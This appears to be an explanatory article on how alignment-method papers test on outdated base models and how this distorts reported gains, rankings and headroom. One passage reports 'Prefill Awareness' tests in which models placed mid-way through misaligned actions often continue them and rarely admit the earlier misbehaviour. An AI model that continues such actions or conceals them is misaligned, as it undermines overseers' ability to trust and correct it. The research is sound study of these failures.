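# Outdated base models in tests of alignment methods

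## What a test of an alignment method measures

Alignment methods are training procedures that make a language model behave more as its developers or users want, such as by following instructions, giving answers people prefer, and refusing harmful requests. Few researchers can afford to train a language model from scratch, so they usually test a new method by applying it and several older ones to an existing open model and comparing the scores. By the time the paper appears, the open model is often one or more generations old. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (July 2026), for instance, relied mainly on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from a model family that dates from 2023. Readers mostly want to know what a method will do for the models they train now. How much they can learn about this from a test on an older model depends on what the test measures, and therefore on the stage of training at which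 the method is applied.

### How developers make a language model

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved weights) from the previous stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a recent family of open models, lists about 22 trillion pre-training tokens for some of them, from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Many developers now add mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen data, about 1.9 trillion tokens for K2-Horizon.

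A model at this point continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is prompted with "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to respond to instructions. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data are instructions paired with good responses, in a fixed chat format, and only the response tokens count towards the loss.

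Preference training comes next, with data that record which of two responses is better. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. The best possible model under the RLHF objective has a closed form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on each preference pair:

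L = −log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference model, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how close the model stays to the reference. Relative to the reference, training raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. The reference is normally the checkpoint from which training starts, so in DPO the starting model is both the model to be improved and a term in the formula.

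Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known result or writing code that must pass tests. The model generates several attempts, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes attempts like those more likely.

### Base models, instruct models and backbones

*Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, makes the usual distinction between base models, which have only been pre-trained, and instruct models, which have also been through some later stage. This distinction has become blurry. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training data often include text in instruction format, so a recent "base" model may have been trained on many questions and answers before any fine-tuning. The later stages also don't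 always come in the same order. The open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) examines include a version of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. The word "backbone" avoids some of this ambiguity because it means whatever checkpoint an alignment method starts from, base or instruct.

Papers have reasons for starting from either a base model or the developer's tuned release. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) did both, setting a pattern that many later papers follow. It introduced a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and tested it on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The "Base" setup ran SFT on the base model with an open dataset and then applied each preference method, so that outsiders could inspect every step. The backbone in the strict sense was therefore still an SFT checkpoint. The "Instruct" setup started from the developer's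 own tuned release, which was stronger, but Meng, Xia and Chen could not tell whether it had received only SFT or full RLHF.

*SLIME* (2026) starts only from base checkpoints, to separate the new method's effect from that of earlier instruction tuning. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) instead leaves out base models because instruct models always did better in SimPO's experiments. That is a weak reason, since a higher final score does not mean that the method added more.

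### The usual experiment and the gain

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a typical recent test in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. Their method, RMiPO, sets one of SimPO's constants automatically for each training example. They compared it with ten other methods on the Base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with UltraFeedback as the main preference dataset. They tuned each of the other methods within its recommended range and kept its best result. One of their main benchmarks was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. A language model judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins, usually corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

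The quantity of interest in such an experiment is the gain. For a method m and a backbone b,

G(m,b) = S(m,b) − S(reference,b)

where S is the benchmark score and the reference is whatever the authors compare against. If the reference is the untouched backbone, a positive gain means that the training helped. If it is DPO, a positive gain means that the new method beat DPO, which is a harder test and generally the one a paper on a new method needs to pass.

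The formula leaves out the benchmark, the judge, the data and the tuning, which must all stay fixed for a comparison between backbones to be valid. Changing the judge alone can reverse a result. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports new scores on the Arena-Hard benchmark for SimPO's released Llama-3-8B Base checkpoints, with GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of an older GPT-4 model. Every preference-trained checkpoint scored below the SFT baseline, although the same checkpoints had scored above it on AlpacaEval 2.

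With these things fixed, the gain still varies with b. Subtracting the DPO scores that Liao and colleagues report on AlpacaEval 2 from those of three other methods gives the following gains, in percentage points of length-corrected win rate. (β-DPO is a variant that adjusts β during training.)

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
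| SimPO | +6.4 | +5.3 | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| β-DPO | +0.6 | −3.2 | +5.3 | +3.1 |
| RMiPO | +7.2 | +11.3 | +7.0 | +8.8 |

A sentence such as "RMiPO outperforms DPO" doesn't specify a backbone. It generalises from the backbones in the table, the newest of which is from 2024, to backbones that nobody tested. The β-DPO results show how much an unlucky choice of backbone can mislead. A paper that used only Mistral-7B Instruct would have reported that β-DPO loses to plain DPO, although it beats DPO on the other three backbones.

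König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of causal inference in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They define the effect of a change in training as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for one training recipe. Whether the effect carries over to a different recipe is a question of external validity, which a clean experiment on the original recipe cannot settle. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, also separates claims about a trained model from claims about a learning algorithm. A paper on an alignment method makes a claim about an algorithm, usually based on two to four trained models.

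### What can change with the backbone

Take an invented example, with scores out of 100 on one benchmark.

| | Older backbone | Newer backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 82 |
| Method A | 50 (gain 10) | 84 (gain 2) |
| Method B | 46 (gain 6) | 86 (gain 4) |

A paper that tested only the older backbone would report that A works, adds 10 points and beats B. On the newer backbone, A's gain is only a fifth as large and B's is two-thirds as large, which puts B ahead. The gains shrink partly because the newer backbone has less room to improve. It starts 18 points below the maximum, while the older one starts 60 points below.

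A case like this can affect several separate conclusions. The first is whether there is a gain at all. In the example both gains stay positive, but A's remaining gain of 2 points could be noise. If the benchmark has 500 prompts and each score is a simple win rate, the difference between two independent scores in this range has a standard error of a little over 2 points. The size of the gain matters to anyone deciding whether the method is worth using, and it can shrink greatly while staying positive. The ranking of methods matters to anyone choosing between A and B. It can stay the same if all the gains shrink together, and it can reverse even when every method still beats the reference.

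The explanation of why the method works is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a benchmark score does not measure it. Liao and colleagues argue that RMiPO succeeds because an obvious alternative signal, the gap in log-likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, is too weak to guide training. They found that these gaps cluster near zero on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, though the shape of the distribution differs markedly between the two. The explanation therefore rests on measurements of only two models. On a third, the gaps might be informative, and RMiPO might still outperform other methods for a different reason.

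### Staleness, size and family

Staleness is how much the base model tested in a paper differs from the models readers think its conclusion applies to. The models can differ in release date, capability and training recipe.

A model's release date is the easiest measure of how outdated it is. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, an audit of papers that evaluate language models, Gabashvili (2026) subtracts the release date of each paper's newest model from the paper's publication date. She separately records whether a successor was already out, and she treats neither measure as evidence that the findings have stopped being true. A paper's own date is a poor guide to the age of its models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

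*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. The median paper in its audit tested models 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The audit covers applied uses of language models in fields such as medicine and law, not alignment methods. For alignment methods, current open models are often a fairer comparison than the best available model, because outsiders cannot train a model whose weights are closed. The same base model can therefore be badly outdated for a claim about frontier systems but only slightly outdated for a claim about what a university group could train this year.

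Training recipes have changed greatly in a few years. According to Lambert, the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 began with about 10,000 instruction examples, followed by a reward model and RLHF. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, and finished with a small RLVR run. DeepSeek R1 then made RLVR a large-scale stage, and several developers have since begun training specialist models and distilling them into one. A later recipe may already fix a problem that a preference method fixed in a lightly tuned 2023 model.

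There is some direct evidence that the recipe matters even when size and method stay the same. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes two RLVR runs that differed only in whether the starting checkpoint had received mid-training. The run with mid-training earned 4.3% more reward, produced responses 12% shorter and broke the required format about a tenth as often. Both runs lasted just 20 updates and used the same method, so they show that the recipe affects how training goes, but not whether it affects which method performs best. Recipes are also the hardest of the three lines to check from outside. Outsiders can check them when a release includes a checkpoint and training data mixtures for every major stage, as the one in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does, but many developers disclose much less.

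Outdated models are often small as well, and the two faults are easy to confuse. A 7-billion-parameter model released last month is small but not old. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows that size alone can change how methods rank. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, SimPO came last of five methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with 38.7%, and first on the 7-billion one, with 85.8%. Both models belong to the same generation, so age cannot account for the reversal. (Li trained the larger model with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but at 3 billion parameters LoRA and full training gave nearly the same scores.) Gringras and Salahshoor make a similar distinction. If a paper tests a weaker model when a stronger sibling came out within 90 days of it, they count this as "tier lag" rather than temporal lag.

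Testing on too few model families is a separate problem from testing on outdated models. The four backbones that Liao and colleagues use come from only two families and two pre-training runs, so they offer less variety than their number suggests. König and colleagues point out that the effect of a training change can differ substantially between families, which would be true even if every family were new. Liao and colleagues list the lack of tests on ten-billion-parameter models as a limitation, but they do not mention the age of their models. Using a current 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral or Meta would fix the age problem but not the limits on size and family.

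## Why papers use older base models

A team with a new preference-training method needs older methods' scores for comparison. The cheapest way to get them is to copy an earlier paper's base model, training data and benchmarks. The team can then quote that paper's scores, or download its trained models and score them again, and only has to train models with its own method. But this ties the team to the earlier paper's base model, however old it is. Existing code and limited budgets also discourage switching to a newer one, and the base model gets months older while the new paper is under review.

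### How one set-up spread

The four SimPO set-ups from 2024 are a well-documented case. Meng and colleagues took part of their design from Zephyr, a 2023 chat model built on Mistral-7B and trained with SFT on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations, and then with preference training on UltraFeedback. They applied the same steps to Llama-3-8B, added the two Instruct set-ups, and published tuned results for nine methods on all four. They also urged other researchers to adopt these settings "for better and fairer comparisons". The models were fairly new when the preprint appeared in May 2024, a month after Meta released Llama 3.

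In March 2025 Liu and colleagues' survey compared DPO variants from the same four starting points, this time on six tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. In February 2026 Pang, Zhu and colleagues proposed MixDPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. MixDPO applies DPO to pairs with a clear winner and ordinary SFT to the rest. They followed SimPO's Base set-up, with the same two model families and two datasets. For the older methods they mostly downloaded the checkpoints that Meng's team had released.

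The table counts each backbone's age in calendar months at the time of each paper.

| Backbone | Released | SimPO (May 2024) | DPO survey (March 2025) | MixDPO (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | September 2023 | 8 | 18 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | December 2023 | 5 | 15 | not in main tests |
| Llama-3-8B | April 2024 | 1 | 11 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | April 2024 | 1 | 11 | not in main tests |

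Each team had a good reason to use the same models as the team before it, and none had to seek out an old model. Liao and colleagues used all four in their RMiPO experiments, also from 2026.

Other papers reused only part of the design. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, which is three months newer, but kept Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback and the split between base and instruct. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023. Its stated reason for choosing these models was that they differ in size and training stage, which doesn't explain why it used older ones.

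RLVR papers similarly tend to use older models, mainly Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) cites eleven papers from 2025 that used reinforcement learning to improve the mathematics of Qwen 2.5 models. *BV-Blend* (2026), which proposes a way to make RLVR training more stable, still used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as its main model in June 2026. In RLVR too, the choice of base model depends on which checkpoints have been released. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used public checkpoints that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning as its comparison models. One of these groups had started from Mistral-7B-v0.1, so a model from September 2023 was still in use in May 2026.

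### Tuned settings and ready-made code

Reusing a base model can save many training runs, because a team that switches to a new one has to retune every rival method. Meng and colleagues found that every method they tested, including plain DPO, needed careful tuning to do its best. Once all the methods were tuned, many DPO variants were no better than DPO itself. Trying three learning rates and three values of one other constant for each of nine methods would take 81 training runs on one base model, before any repeats to measure noise.

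The Instruct set-ups need new data as well. Meng's team generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt with each backbone, then used a separate scoring model to select the best and worst as the preference pair. With roughly 60,000 prompts, adding a new backbone requires generating and scoring about 300,000 responses.

The best argument for keeping an older base model is that it can make comparisons between methods fairer. A team that switches to a current model but runs the older methods at their default settings will probably overstate its own method's advantage. Testing on Llama-3-8B against well-tuned versions of those methods can avoid this, though readers learn less about current models.

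Quoting old scores is riskier than reusing old checkpoints. Pang's team scored the released models again, and on Llama-3-8B Base they measured a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 9.4% for DPO, compared with 18.2% in the SimPO paper. The uncorrected win rates were close, at 16.8% and 15.5% respectively. If the team had copied the old length-corrected score, DPO would have looked about twice as good as it did in their own evaluation. Software versions can also change scores. The released Llama 3 checkpoints need an early version of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because a later version can add a duplicate start marker to each prompt.

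The available tools make the old set-up the easiest to start with. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, still hosts the SimPO checkpoints from May and June 2024, including models trained with the rival methods. The example configurations in Nous Research's *Simpo Training* guide use Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama 3 8B as starting models. ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm*, a tutorial for another training library, uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A newcomer who follows either guide as written will train a model released in 2023 or 2024.

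### Budgets

GPU memory limits the size of model that a university group can train. With the usual optimizer, training all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, plus space for the text being processed. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, and DPO's frozen reference model adds about 16 gigabytes. A few H100 GPUs, with 80 gigabytes each, can hold that. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,120 gigabytes, far more than the 640 in a standard eight-GPU server. Meng and colleagues used one such server for their timing tests on Llama-3-8B.

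Groups with less hardware use smaller models or update fewer weights. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six training methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using LoRA to limit the computation. Other teams run the full comparison on one main model and a shorter version on the rest. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of ways to remove bad preference data, uses Llama-3-8B as its main model, then tests the two best cleaning methods on four others, including Mistral-7B and Phi-2.

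A tight budget explains the use of small models much better than the use of old ones, because the cost of a run depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text. New small models keep coming out. For example, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) dates Qwen3.5-9B to 2 March 2026 in its list of tested systems, and fine-tuning it should cost about as much per token as fine-tuning Llama-3-8B. Switching to a newer model is hard to afford for a group with little money because it must also tune the competing methods again, make new preference data and adapt the code.

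Newer models can also be awkward to work with. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models to carry out multi-step tasks. Before this training, Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded more often than the newer Qwen 3 models, which the paper attributes to Qwen 3's tendency to write very long reasoning that got in the way of the task. After training, Qwen 3 did much better on the hardest tests.

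The same experiments show that an older base model can help identify the cause of a failure. An earlier method called LOOP had worked well on Qwen 2.5, but on Qwen 3 the variety of the model's outputs collapsed early in training. To check whether the model or the code was responsible, the experiments were repeated on Qwen 2.5 32B. These runs matched and then beat the earlier results, and LOOP did not suffer the rapid collapse, which suggests that the model was responsible.

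Some questions also need several checkpoints from one model's training, which developers don't always release. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies RLVR that uses the model's own majority answer in place of a known correct one. To see how the model's training stage before RLVR affects the results, the paper compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had received only the SFT stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. Llama 3.1 was suitable because an outside group had published that intermediate checkpoint. Other papers use an older model because it still shows the fault their method is meant to fix.

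Experimental control is a weaker reason for using an older model, since a single newer model would provide the same control. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) explains that using a single backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, helped isolate the effects of training, and warns that the results may not hold for other model families or sizes.

### Review and resubmission

Base models get older between the experiments and the time readers see the results. SimPO's preprint used Llama 3 when the model was one month old. By the time Meng and colleagues presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, the model was eight months old. If a paper is rejected and the team resubmits it to another conference, the delay adds more months unless the team runs new experiments in the meantime.

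Gabashvili gives the most detailed figures on how much of the delay occurs before and after submission. Her audit covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compare language models with each other or with some standard. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. For the 545 journal articles with a known submission date, the median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. In 494 of these articles, the tested model had a successor by the time of publication, and in 80.6% of those 494, the successor already existed when the journal received the manuscript.

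Faster journals would therefore remove only part of the lag. But the 299 days include planning, experiments, writing and any time the manuscript spent at journals that rejected it, so they are not all delay by the authors. The data cannot separate these stages. Preprints, which skip formal review, had a median model age of 218 days when posted. Gabashvili estimates that, after adjusting for year and for how she found each paper, models in preprints were 109 days younger at posting than models in journal manuscripts were at submission. In a regression with more controls, publication format no longer made a significant difference.

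Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, attribute the lag more to researchers choosing old models than to slow research. They collected 11,628 records of medical papers from the PubMed database and could compute a lag for 5,775 of them. Randomised trials, which take a long time to run, tested models 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. But among papers that tested a model family still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. The difference arose because 62% of trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

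That conclusion goes too far. A trial that began with a current model in 2023 and finished in 2026 could easily end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. Comparing only the papers on families still in development therefore excludes many of the slowest projects, and it leaves just 22 trials. The study shows that the choice of model accounts for most of the measured difference, but a slow project and a poor choice can look the same in its data.

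### How far behind the published models are

Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's capability index to measure how much weaker older models are, which age in days does not show. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept the 18,574 that evaluated language models. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could compute one, and it has been growing by about 4 points a year.

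The gap is much smaller, at 3.52 points, among the 746 papers that give a test date and use models with a score on the index. That is less than half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. One plausible reason for the difference is that the audit had to estimate the test date for most papers. If a test took place earlier than estimated, the audit compared the model with rivals that did not exist yet, which makes 10.45 too high. Another is that researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, in which case 3.52 is too low for the literature as a whole. The typical paper is behind by either figure, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test why researchers chose the models they did.

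The other audits also find a lag, but its length varies. Gabashvili cites a study of 5,343 medical papers by Kim and colleagues in which the median model was 14.2 months old, and she finds the same median in her own collection of 1,426 health-related publications. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* reports a median of 281 days across 40 records, with 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 for the 14 preprints. The paper uses records picked by hand to cover many kinds of study, so its medians describe only those records. Only three of the 40 clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model, which suggests that teams rarely update finished experiments.

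### Dropping models faster while falling further behind

These results seem at first to conflict with evidence that researchers now abandon models sooner. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models across about 108,000 papers that cite them. She used a classifier to separate papers that used a model in their methods, including by fine-tuning it, from those that only mentioned it, then fitted a curve to each model's yearly use. Among the 57 models with a visible peak, each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan, defined as the time a model's use stays above half its peak.

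Use of newer models peaks sooner after release, but the delay is still long. Use of models from 2019 peaked about 4.0 years after release, compared with 2.0 years for 2022 models and 1.5 years for 2023 models. The delay for 2023 models is about 550 days, close to the median of 531 days that Gabashvili found for 2026.

Meanwhile developers release new models more often. The number of generations by which a paper is behind is roughly

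generations behind = age of the model at publication ÷ time between releases

Papers can fall more generations behind even when researchers switch to newer base models sooner. For example, if the typical age of a paper's base model falls from 24 months to 18 while the time between releases falls from 12 months to 6, papers go from two generations behind to three.

In Gabashvili's audit, the median age of the models used fell slightly, from 557 days in 2025 to 531 in 2026, but the 90th percentile rose from 996 to 1,295 days. The share of publications that came out after the model's successor also rose, from 92% to 97%. In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the average lag rose from 1.3 quarters in early 2023 to 6.1 in mid-2026. They estimate that it would have reached 10.9 if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families, so the move to newer models offset only a little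 over half of the increase.

Some of the trend comes from how the audits work. In early 2023, almost no widely used chat model was more than a few months old, so the lag could hardly have been long. Gabashvili took most of her 2023 papers from existing reviews and nearly all of her 2026 papers from new searches. Trišović required at least three years of recorded use and left out models whose use was still rising, so her results provide little evidence about models from 2024 or later. Her classifier found only about 58% of the sentences that reported real use, although this should affect the counts more than the timing of the peaks.

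### Papers that propose alignment methods

These audits mostly cover applied studies, in which researchers use a finished model as a tool or test it, for example on a medical exam. Many of those models are commercial, and all 40 records in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* include an OpenAI system. Trišović counts papers that fine-tune models but does not report them separately. There appears to be no comparable audit of papers that propose alignment methods.

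The lag in alignment papers could be shorter or longer than in medical studies of chatbots. It could be shorter because machine learning researchers usually post preprints, which tend to use newer models. It could be longer because anyone who has downloaded Mistral-7B can train it indefinitely, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial model and force its users to switch. Alignment researchers also often reuse earlier comparisons, which encourages them to keep using older base models. A doctor testing a chatbot has less need to reuse earlier comparisons.

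For now there are only examples. The table lists ten papers from 2026 on preference training or reinforcement learning. It is not a survey, and some of the papers also tested models not listed. The last column gives the release month of the newest model family shown for each paper. The months for the Qwen families come from the model list in *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (2025).

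| Paper | Training | Backbones | Newest family released |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | Preference | Mainly Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | December 2023 |
| Liao and colleagues | Preference | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Base and Instruct | April 2024 |
| *LSC-DPO* | Preference | SimPO's Llama-3-8B Base checkpoints | April 2024 |
| Pang and colleagues | Preference | Mistral-7B-v0.1, Llama-3-8B | April 2024 |
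| Li | Several methods | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | September 2024 |
| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | Preference and reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B | July 2025 |
| *BV-Blend* | RLVR | Qwen 2.5, Llama-3.1-8B | September 2024 |
| *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* | RLVR | Qwen2.5-1.5B, a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, Llama-3.1-8B | January 2025 |
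| *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | RLVR | Mistral-7B-v0.1, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Qwen 3 | April 2025 |
| *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* | Reinforcement learning | Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3 | April 2025 |

None of the listed backbones dates from 2026. This is expected for papers posted in February or March, but the June and July papers appeared at least three months after Qwen3.5-9B. The oldest backbones appear mostly in the preference-training papers, four of which use the two model families that SimPO used. This pattern could be chance, since the sample is only ten papers chosen for convenience. A proper audit would record when each team ran its experiments and which open models of similar size were available then.

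## How the starting model limits the measured gain

A model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests can improve by at most 5 percentage points. The gap between a model's starting score and the best possible score is its headroom. Newer models tend to start higher on the benchmarks that alignment papers use, so they have less headroom. A method can therefore produce a smaller gain on a newer model even if it fixes the same proportion of failures. A stronger starting model can also make the training data less useful and the scoring less informative.

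### One gain on three scales

A simple way to allow for different starting scores is to divide the improvement by the headroom:

share of headroom closed = (score − start) / (optimum − start)

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) scores each method by the share of the gap between the starting model's score and the optimum that the method closes. A share of 1 means the model reached the optimum, 0 means nothing changed, and a negative share means the model got worse. When the optimum is 100%, the share equals the fraction of failures the method removed.

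Another option is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success after training by the odds before. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. In the earlier invented example, Method A raised the older backbone from 40 to 50 and the newer one from 82 to 84.

| Scale | Older backbone, 40 to 50 | Newer backbone, 82 to 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 2 |
| Share of headroom closed | 17% | 11% |
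| Odds ratio (1 means no effect) | 1.5 | 1.15 |

Method A's gain shrank by four-fifths on the newer model when measured in points, but by only a third as a share of headroom. Method B went from 40 to 46 on the older model and from 82 to 86 on the newer one, so its gain fell from 6 points to 4. But B worked better on the newer model when measured by share of headroom, which rose from 10% to 22%, or by odds ratio, which rose from 1.28 to 1.35.

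The score that would count as full transfer also depends on the scale. The newer backbone would reach 92 if A added the same 10 points, 85 if A closed the same share of headroom, and 87 if the odds ratio were the same.

Points are the most useful scale for someone who wants to know how many more responses in a hundred will be acceptable. The share shows how much of the remaining problem a method solves. On a single backbone and benchmark, the starting score is fixed and all three measures rise with the final score, so the choice of scale does not affect which method wins. A rank reversal like the one between A and B therefore cannot come from the scale.

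Dividing by a small headroom also magnifies noise. With 500 prompts and independent scores, the standard error of A's share is about 5 percentage points on the older backbone and 13 on the newer one. The 11% share on the newer backbone is therefore compatible with no effect, and also with a larger effect than on the older one. It would take about 2,800 prompts for a 2-point gain to be twice its standard error. Errors in the optimum also change the share more for strong models. If mistakes in the answer key mean that a perfect model would score 95, A's share rises from 11% to 15% on the newer backbone, but only from 17% to 18% on the older one.

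### AlignBeam on weak and strong backbones

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested a safety method called AlignBeam on models with very different starting scores. AlignBeam changes how a model generates text without changing its weights. For the first few tokens of a response, it blends the model's next-token probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The original model then continues by itself, and a judge model picks the safest of three versions.

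The table gives the refusal rate on 687 harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. A response counts as a refusal if it contains one of 22 set phrases, such as "I cannot". The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

| Backbone | Start | With AlignBeam | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.5% | 76.4% | 64.9 | 73% | 25 |
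| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 90.8% | 73.9 | 89% | 49 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 28.1% | 91.1% | 63.0 | 88% | 26 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 34.5% | 88.5% | 54.0 | 82% | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 84.6% | 92.1% | 7.5 | 49% | 2.1 |

AlignBeam's gain of 7.5 points on Qwen3-8B-Base was much smaller than its gains on the other models, but it removed about half of that model's failures. Its effect there was still the weakest on all three scales, so the limited room for improvement explains only part of the difference. Four of the five backbones finished between 88% and 92%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the remaining limits largely to the helper model, which would explain the similar final scores. The gain is then roughly a common final score minus the starting score, and depends mostly on the choice of backbone.

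Qwen3 is the newest family in the table, but age is not the only difference between the models. Qwen3-8B-Base is also the only backbone that shares a vocabulary with the helper, and the medical and finance models had lost some of their safety behaviour in specialist training.

The gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score limits the measured gain but does not predict it. Before Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an automatic judge already rated 99.8% of the model's AdvBench responses safe, so the score could rise by at most 0.2 points. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of longer and more disguised requests, the same model started at 62.2%, but AlignBeam lowered its score by 10.2 points.

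### Choosing a model that still has the fault

Researchers often choose a weaker or older model on purpose, because they can only test a repair on a model that has the fault, and faults can be much rarer in newer models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) placed models partway through a misaligned course of action and measured how often they avoided continuing it. Claude 3 Haiku avoided it about 58% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 94%, so a perfect repair could add about 42 points to the older model but only about 6 to the newer one. For similar reasons, Chen and colleagues used only models that initially scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark, and chose the one with the most room to improve.

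Testing a method on models that have the fault it is meant to fix is sound when the claim is about such models, just as a drug trial enrols patients who have the disease. People use medical and financial models whose specialist training has weakened their refusals, so AlignBeam's large gains on such models are relevant to those users. An older model can also show whether an idea works at all before anyone pays for a larger test.

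The trouble starts when readers take the average gain as a forecast for their own models. If a method always closes a share c of the headroom, then

average gain = c × average headroom

A method's average gain depends partly on which backbones the team chose. With c at 50%, backbones that start at 30, 40 and 50 gain an average of 30 points, while those that start at 80, 85 and 90 gain 7.5. AlignBeam's average gain over its five backbones is 52.7 points. Without Qwen3-8B-Base it would be 64.0, and if four of the five had gained as little as Qwen3-8B-Base and one as much as Llama-3.1-8B, it would be 20.8.

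Choosing the lowest-scoring model can also create a false gain. Suppose five models each have a true success rate of 50%, and a team tests each on its own sample of 200 prompts. By chance, the lowest score will be about 46% on average. If the team trains that model with a method that has no effect and scores it on fresh prompts, it will seem to have gained about 4 points. Scoring the untrained model on the same fresh prompts removes this error.

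Teams can sometimes keep a current model and work on a different fault that it still has. In the *Prefill Awareness* tests, even models that stopped misbehaving rarely pointed out what had gone wrong earlier. The best, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so about 48% of the time, and most did so less than 10% of the time. A method that taught models to admit earlier misbehaviour would have plenty of room to improve recent ones.

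### Preference data written by older models

Fixed preference datasets can fall behind the models trained on them. UltraFeedback's answers, for example, come from a pool of models available in 2023. A weak starting model can learn a lot from those answers, but a stronger one may already write better answers.

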